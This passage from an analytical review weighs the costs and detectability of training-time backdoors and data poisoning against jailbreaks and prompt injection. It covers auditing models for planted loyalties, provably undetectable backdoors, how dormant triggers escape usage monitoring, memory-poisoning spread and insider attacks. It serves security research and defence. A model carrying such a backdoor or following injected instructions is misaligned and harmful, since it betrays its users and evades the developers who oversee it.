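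Defenders also have to know what to look for inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that changes the output language. Language probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to switch. A probe for the planted behavior may therefore not detect it until very late in the network.

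### Asking the model

An auditor can also question a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to favor Reagan. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. They also asked simple questions about the model's favorite things and ran prefill audits, in which the auditor writes the beginning of a revealing sentence and the model completes it. The prefill method came from a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues on auditing models for hidden objectives.

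Petri's scores for the poisoned models were close to those for a clean one. The simple questions did much better, with the judge flagging a problem in 100% of the tests on poisoned models and 30% of the tests on the clean model. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of the models flagged at those rates would be poisoned. The flags could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

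The audits did much worse when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had the same difficulty with the narrow secret loyalty described earlier.

Some backdoors have side effects that an auditor might notice. *ToxScreen* reports that some of its poisoned models scored very differently on truthfulness tests, or became easier to jailbreak in general. But a careful attacker would try to avoid these effects, and an auditor needs a clean version of the model to know what its scores should have been.

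### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor that no test would find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

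They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test gives almost exactly the same results on backdoored models as on honestly trained ones:

Pr(test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0.

A test could flag 90% of backdoored models, but it would also flag 90% of clean models. A test is "efficient" if it finishes in a practical amount of time as the model gets larger.

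The weaker of the two kinds of proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the results. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce. If an application contains a valid signature, the model changes its decision. Without the key, the bank can't find an application on which the altered model differs from the original, unless it can forge signatures. The bank also can't make a new backdoored application by studying old ones.

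In the stronger form, the bank can inspect the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. This version uses random Fourier features, a training method that measures many randomly chosen features of the input and learns how much weight to give each. The company follows the method exactly but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random. To tell these from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a problem related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve such problems, and they base some modern encryption on that belief. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a very simple neural network, under a different assumption.

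Both constructions need an attacker who controls the training process or can alter the finished model. Someone who posts web pages can do neither, and the developer chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because statistical tests can find the traces it leaves. The stronger proofs also cover systems much simpler than a language model.

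In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes part of this distinction. The theorem concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, which may be much more complicated than a single word. If a poisoner can teach a model the rule using m examples, labeled by whether each input should set off the backdoor, then a defender with m labeled examples of the same kind can run the same training process and get a working copy of the rule. The poisoner can't teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

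Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender has access to the weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, so it doesn't show that a defender can discover a backdoor in the first place. Kaneko expects the examples to come from red teaming or from investigations after an incident, but an attacker who uses a backdoor twice a year may never supply enough. The theorem also excludes poisons whose text the attacker has optimized to encode a secret, so it seems not to cover the method in *Winter Soldier*.

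### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around after n, as hours do on a clock. P is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

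P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. The defender never asks P for x + y directly, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to that sum gains nothing. If the errors are independent, all three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating the calculation with 101 different values of u and taking the most common answer gives the right result at least 99% of the time.

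The 2024 paper proves similar results for several kinds of prediction problem, including ones where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. The defender needs to know something about the true answers, but doesn't need to trust the model at all or see its weights.

Nobody has shown how to do this for a general conversation. A sum can be split into random sums whose results combine to give the exact answer, but there is no obvious way to split a request to review code into unrelated random requests. Rewording the request might remove a trigger that is a fixed string, but not one that depends on the subject. Existing methods for language models change the weights, as in the removal tests described earlier. Matsuoka cites one that made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger, but it comes with no proof that the backdoor is gone.

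### Dormant triggers and logged attempts

Searching for a jailbreak on a closed model leaves a record in the developer's usage logs from the first attempt, while a backdoor leaves none until someone supplies the trigger. If monitoring had a 0.1% chance of catching each request, independently of the others, an attacker running the random search described earlier would have a 53% chance (0.999⁶³⁰) of going unnoticed through the 630 or so requests needed on Grok, and an 11% chance through the 2,200 needed on Gemini. Someone who used a backdoor once would have a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed.

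The real difference could be larger, because a failed jailbreak attempt usually contains an obviously forbidden request, while a programmer whose file happens to contain a trigger looks like any other user. Developers then have to notice the resulting output, which is easier if an agent runs a strange command than if it writes slightly less secure code.

A backdoor's owner can lose more by being caught than a jailbreaker can. The jailbreaker may only need a new account, but a developer who works out the backdoor's trigger can block it for everyone and search old logs for earlier uses. The owner therefore has a reason to use the backdoor rarely, which makes it less valuable.

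Prompt injection falls between the two. An attacker can test the attack privately on an open model, so the target's developer may see nothing until the real attack begins. The hidden instructions are then in a document that the victim or the developer can read, although they may not look until something has gone wrong.

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep logs and scan the weights, but it often can't inspect the training data. A customer of a closed model usually can't access the weights or the data, so it has to rely on the developer to search both.

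## Which attack pays for which attacker

Training-time and inference-time attacks achieve different things, so a third view holds that neither is better in general. A jailbreak gets its user an answer the same day, while a backdoor may give whoever planted it some control over a product for months, starting on a date they don't choose. Which is worth more depends on what the attacker wants and on what else they could do with the same money and effort.

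### What real attackers choose

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, although researchers have published many powerful mathematical attacks. The title refers to attacks that use a model's weights to calculate how to change an input.

In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no such attack in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector was unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known to security workers for decades.

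Their explanation is that attackers pick the strategy that achieves their objective with the fewest resources, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Researchers seldom count people's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars.

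Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also assume that nobody attacks unless the benefit exceeds the cost. They asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could reach. Only 6.6% said outsiders had access to their training data, while 39.5% said outsiders could query the model. 4.7% allowed both, which an outsider needs to plant a backdoor and then trigger it. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about models trained on the open web, where anyone can publish something that a developer may collect. Even among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, one in ten took more than 75% of it from public sources.

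A more recent paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), also says that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models. But it cites work by Apruzzese's and Grosse's teams for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two indexes of internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 prompt injections on 11,700 pages. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce junk, and about 4,100 came from people trying to stop AI systems from reusing their content. The search relied on known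 English phrases, so it would have missed disguised attacks. It would also have missed pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

Google scanned the same public archive of web pages and mostly found individual website authors running experiments or pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Google's count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

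These studies are good evidence that attackers use the cheapest attack that works. They are weaker evidence that training-time attacks are rare, because undiscovered backdoors don't appear in incident records. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their slides, where they conclude that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

### The return on a training-time attack

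A poisoner needs four things to go right. The poison has to get into the training data, the model has to learn the planted behavior, the behavior has to survive later training, and nobody must find it before it pays off. If V is what success is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of trying, then

expected return = P(included) × P(learned) × P(survives) × P(undetected) × V − C.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. As an invented example, take

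0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0225,

or about 2%. To break even on average, the attacker needs a prize of C/0.0225, or about 44 times the cost. An attempt that costs $1,000 has to offer more than $44,000.

All four numbers are guesses, though researchers have measured parts of some of them:

- **Inclusion.** Graf and colleagues measured how often comments on stored web pages pass one open dataset's filters. Nobody outside a closed developer knows the chance that enough poison gets past that developer's filters.
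- **Learning.** This is the best measured step, but the results depend on the behavior. Small models reliably learned to produce gibberish, while success with a malicious command depended heavily on the wording of the poison.
- **Survival.** Experiments have produced rates from almost zero to almost 100%.
- **Staying undetected.** Tests of scanners show how often they catch backdoors that researchers planted. The rate for real attackers is unknown, because measuring it would require counting the backdoors that nobody has found.

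Multiplying averages from separate experiments can also give the wrong answer, because the steps aren't independent. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and poison has a 55% chance of getting into their data and a 90% chance of staying hidden once there. For the careful half, the chances are 5% and 10%. The averages are still 30% and 50%, which multiply to 15%. But the true chance of both is (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1)/2, or 25%, because the developers who let poison in are mostly the ones who don't find it. With the other two numbers unchanged, the overall chance rises to 3.75% and the required prize falls to about 27 times the cost.

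Dependence can also hurt the attacker, because more poison makes a behavior easier to learn and more likely to survive but gives the developer more to find. An attacker therefore can't combine the best result for learning from one study with the best result for stealth from another.

Breaking even isn't enough to make poisoning the right choice, since the attacker could attack the finished model instead. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker wants n successes worth v each, the return on that attack is

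n × (v − c/p).

A rational attacker compares the two returns, and also compares both with ordinary crime.

### Someone who wants forbidden help

A person who wants a model to answer forbidden questions is better off jailbreaking one or using an open model than poisoning one. The payoff is the same for every attack, so only the expected cost per success matters. With the example's probabilities and a cost of $1,000 per attempt, poisoning costs about $44,000 per success. Jailbreaking one of the weaker leading models costs a few hundred dollars and works the same day.

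Poisoning would be cheaper only if a jailbreak cost more than $44,000 on every model that can do the job. If the attacker must also wait a year, with the 54% chance used earlier that nothing spoils the attack in that time, the threshold rises to about $82,000. Both thresholds are probably too low, because the one experiment that tried to plant a universal jailbreak during pretraining failed when the models never reliably learned it. If the chance of learning is 5% instead of 50%, poisoning costs about $440,000 per success before counting the wait.

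Better access changes the comparison more than patience does. If a paid rater's labels are certain to be used, the inclusion probability is 1 and the cost per success falls to about $13,300, slightly less than the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI estimated for a random search on the best-defended models. But a single rater probably couldn't supply enough labels, and an expert may find a jailbreak for much less than the cost of a random search.

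Open models make the choice even easier. In their review of threats to generative AI, Zhang and colleagues note that uncensored versions of open models already circulate in underground communities, so this attacker may only need to download a model someone else has altered. Poisoning could make sense only if no open model were good enough, and even then, an attacker prepared to wait a year for the poison to work could instead wait for a better open model.

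### A criminal who wants to harm other users

A criminal who wants to steal from other people's agents needs victims, and usually needs them soon. A jailbreak doesn't provide any, so the realistic choice within AI is between prompt injection and a backdoor. If the two cost the same and each victim is worth the same, the backdoor wins only when

chance the backdoor works × its victims > agents that read the injected page × injection success rate.

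The injection success rate can vary widely. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize the pages, which were given in four formats. Closed models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs. The highest rate was 8%, for small open models given the page as plain text, which removes the clues that the instruction was hidden from human readers.

A determined attacker can do far better. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse mock websites under 21 defense setups. The attacker knew how each defense worked and could use feedback to revise a page for up to ten rounds. On average, the agents completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file or entering a password, about 92% of the time. Pages that worked against one agent also worked against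 others without further queries.

If 10,000 agents read an injected page, the criminal gets 60 victims at a 0.6% success rate and 9,200 at 92%. A backdoor with a 2.25% chance of working would need to affect about 2,700 people to match the lower figure on average, and about 409,000 to match the higher one. The two success rates come from different tasks, and only the browsing experiment measured a complete theft or download, so a skilled criminal's real success rate could lie anywhere between them.

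The criminal also gets quick feedback from the page. If it fails, they can change it that afternoon, while a poisoner whose attack fails may have to wait for the next model. The criminal can also expect the opportunity to last, because companies don't have a permanent fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

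The ranking would reverse if defenses made injections fail almost every time, or if the criminal couldn't get agents to read the page. The second condition may already hold for many criminals. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular sites, and user comments accounted for less than 2% of the injections in the web crawl. A criminal who doesn't control a busy website may find it cheaper to send ordinary phishing emails.

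### A state or insider who wants lasting influence

Someone who wants a model to secretly favor them in many users' conversations over a long period has the best reason to attack training, because a jailbreak or an injection affects only the conversations in which it appears.

At the example's probabilities, an outside campaign that costs $1 million pays off only if the prize is worth more than about $44 million. Influence over a model that writes software or supports a rival's military could plausibly be worth more than that to a state. But the secret loyalties described earlier are much harder to plant than a fixed response. If the chance that the model learns the loyalty is again 5%, the prize must exceed $440 million, and the state might prefer to recruit an employee.

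An insider has very different numbers. Someone who controls part of the training process can make sure the poison is included, test whether the model learned it, and plant it late enough that little training follows. With invented values,

1 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43,

so the prize needs to be only about 2.3 times the cost. That cost includes recruiting the insider and the risk of prison, so it may still be large.

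Detection now matters most, because a discovered loyalty can do its principal more harm than an attack that never worked. Let u be the chance of staying undetected and L the loss from exposure. The insider's expected return becomes

0.95 × 0.9 × [u × V − (1 − u) × L] − C.

At u = 0.5, the attack loses money whenever exposure would cost as much as success is worth, but at u = 0.9 it can still pay if exposure would cost several times what success is worth. A developer who can't prevent every insider attack can therefore deter some by making discovery more likely.

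The attacker's goal can also reverse the ranking. A state that wants one organization's files next week would do better with a stolen password or an injected document than with a backdoor in next year's model. It can also use the same text for both kinds of attack, since an article like those the Pravda network publishes can enter a model's training data and turn up in a chatbot's search results.

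### Between the two kinds

Several attacks have some of the persistence of poisoning and also give the attacker some of the feedback that jailbreaking provides. The table compares them by when the attacker has to act, what the attacker can learn beforehand and whom the attack can reach.

| Attack | Timing | Feedback | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection on a web page | After the model's release | Tests on the attacker's own copy of an agent, and changes at any time | Agents that read the page |
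| Poisoned retrieval store | After release | Good if the attacker can query the system | People whose questions bring up the document |
| Poisoned agent memory | After release | Tests on a similar agent | Agents that use that memory |
| Fine-tuning through a developer's interface | After the base model's release | Full tests of the altered copy | Users of that copy |
| Tampered open weights | Before the victim downloads the model | Full tests before release | Everyone who uses or builds on the model |

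A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a system searches when someone asks a question, adding the best matches to the model's input. Fendley and colleagues include attacks on these stores in their review of poisoning, but Pustozerova and colleagues stress that poisoned outside data takes effect at inference time. A retrieval attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it belongs with inference-time attacks, but it lasts as long as the poisoned document stays in the store.

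The economics are also mixed. The attacker still has to get a document in and keep it hidden, but the model doesn't have to learn anything and later training can't remove the document. Without those two steps, the chance of success in the example is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the attacker breaks even if the payoff is about seven times the cost. The payoff must be larger once the attacker allows for the chance that the system doesn't pick the document or the model doesn't follow it.

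Many agents save notes for later sessions, and an injection that gets a harmful instruction into those notes can keep working after the original page is gone. Matsuoka points out that deleting a malicious email doesn't clean a memory it has already altered, and that replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on. An attack stored in an agent's memory could therefore affect a new model, even one trained from scratch.

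It could also carry an attack from one agent to another. Matsuoka gives a worked example, using invented parameters, with two groups of agents. Neither group infects enough of its own members to keep an attack going, but the groups also infect each other, so the number of infected agents initially grows by about 9% per round. With better isolation and limits on what agents can store, each round has about 38% as many infections as the one before, and the attack dies out.

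Slow attacks on memory may be hard to reconstruct. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough to recognize a gradual attack.

Fine-tuning through a developer's interface lets a customer train a private copy of a closed model on their own examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats harmful fine-tuning as a separate class of attack, in which small, carefully chosen datasets weaken a model's safety training or plant malicious behavior. The attacker knows the data will be used and can test the result immediately, which removes two of a poisoner's largest uncertainties. But the attack doesn't affect other customers, who keep using the original model. The method is therefore useful to someone who wants help the developer forbids, provided the developer doesn't catch the training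 examples. A criminal could use it to harm others only by persuading them to use an application built on the altered copy.

An attacker who tampers with open weights can test the attack fully and still reach many users. The attacker can keep adjusting the model until the backdoor works reliably and survives retraining, then publish it. Demand for third-party models is high, since 48.1% of Grosse and colleagues' participants said they fine-tuned them, about seven times the share who let outsiders access their training data.

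The difficulty for the publisher of a tampered model is getting people to choose it over others. Suppose the publisher is certain that the model has learned the backdoor and has a 5% chance of attracting enough users. If the backdoor has a 90% chance of surviving the users' own training and a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the product is 0.0225, the same as for the outside poisoner. But the publisher can watch downloads and give up early if nobody is interested, whereas the poisoner may have to wait for a release to learn anything.

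An attacker who can get a victim to download a model may not need a backdoor. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists distributing malicious models as a way to inject ordinary code and take over the system that loads them. This fits the evidence on real attackers, since hiding a harmful program in a file is an old technique that doesn't depend on what the model learns. A backdoor is more useful when the victim checks files for harmful code but can't check how the model will behave. The backdoor also needs a way to act, and Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated network can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain.

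### Planting first and querying later

An attacker can also create a weakness during training and exploit it at inference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors this way and adds that the trigger could make a model reveal training records. *Securing AI Systems* lists a related attack that leaks training data by combining poisoning with a very large number of queries.

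Splitting the attack gives the poisoner a chance to stop before spending everything. Suppose planting a backdoor costs $1,000 and preparing to exploit it costs another $10,000. An attacker who has to pay for both in advance needs a prize of about $489,000 at a 2.25% chance of success. One who plants the backdoor, queries the released model and pays for the second part only if the trigger works needs about $54,000:

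0.0225 × (V − $10,000) = $1,000, so V ≈ $54,400.

The saving depends on being able to tell whether the backdoor is there, which is hard if it works only occasionally.

The same person doesn't have to carry out both parts. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which one actor plants a dormant instruction in a shared memory or add-on, and another activates it months later with a routine-looking email. Somebody who plants a backdoor could therefore sell the trigger, and a buyer who can test it first would avoid most of the risk that made the original attack unattractive. However, each additional user makes discovery more likely.

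Queries sent to a deployed model can also become poison if a developer later trains on them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies this problem in safeguards that learn from inputs collected during real use, and calls for stronger protection of these systems. A developer who retrains a filter on newly observed jailbreaks lets attackers supply some of its training data. An attacker could send inputs designed to make the filter block harmless requests or overlook requests with a particular feature. Since a developer can retrain a filter in days, the attacker might learn the result much sooner than someone poisoning a large language model, and could then try again.

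Researchers have demonstrated many parts of such combined attacks, including persistent memories, hidden triggers and injections that spread between agents. In the evidence he reviewed up to August 5, 2026, Matsuoka found no public case that connected a dormant implant, its activation and large-scale destruction. Any estimate of the chance of completing the whole sequence is therefore still a guess, even where researchers have measured the success rates of individual steps.
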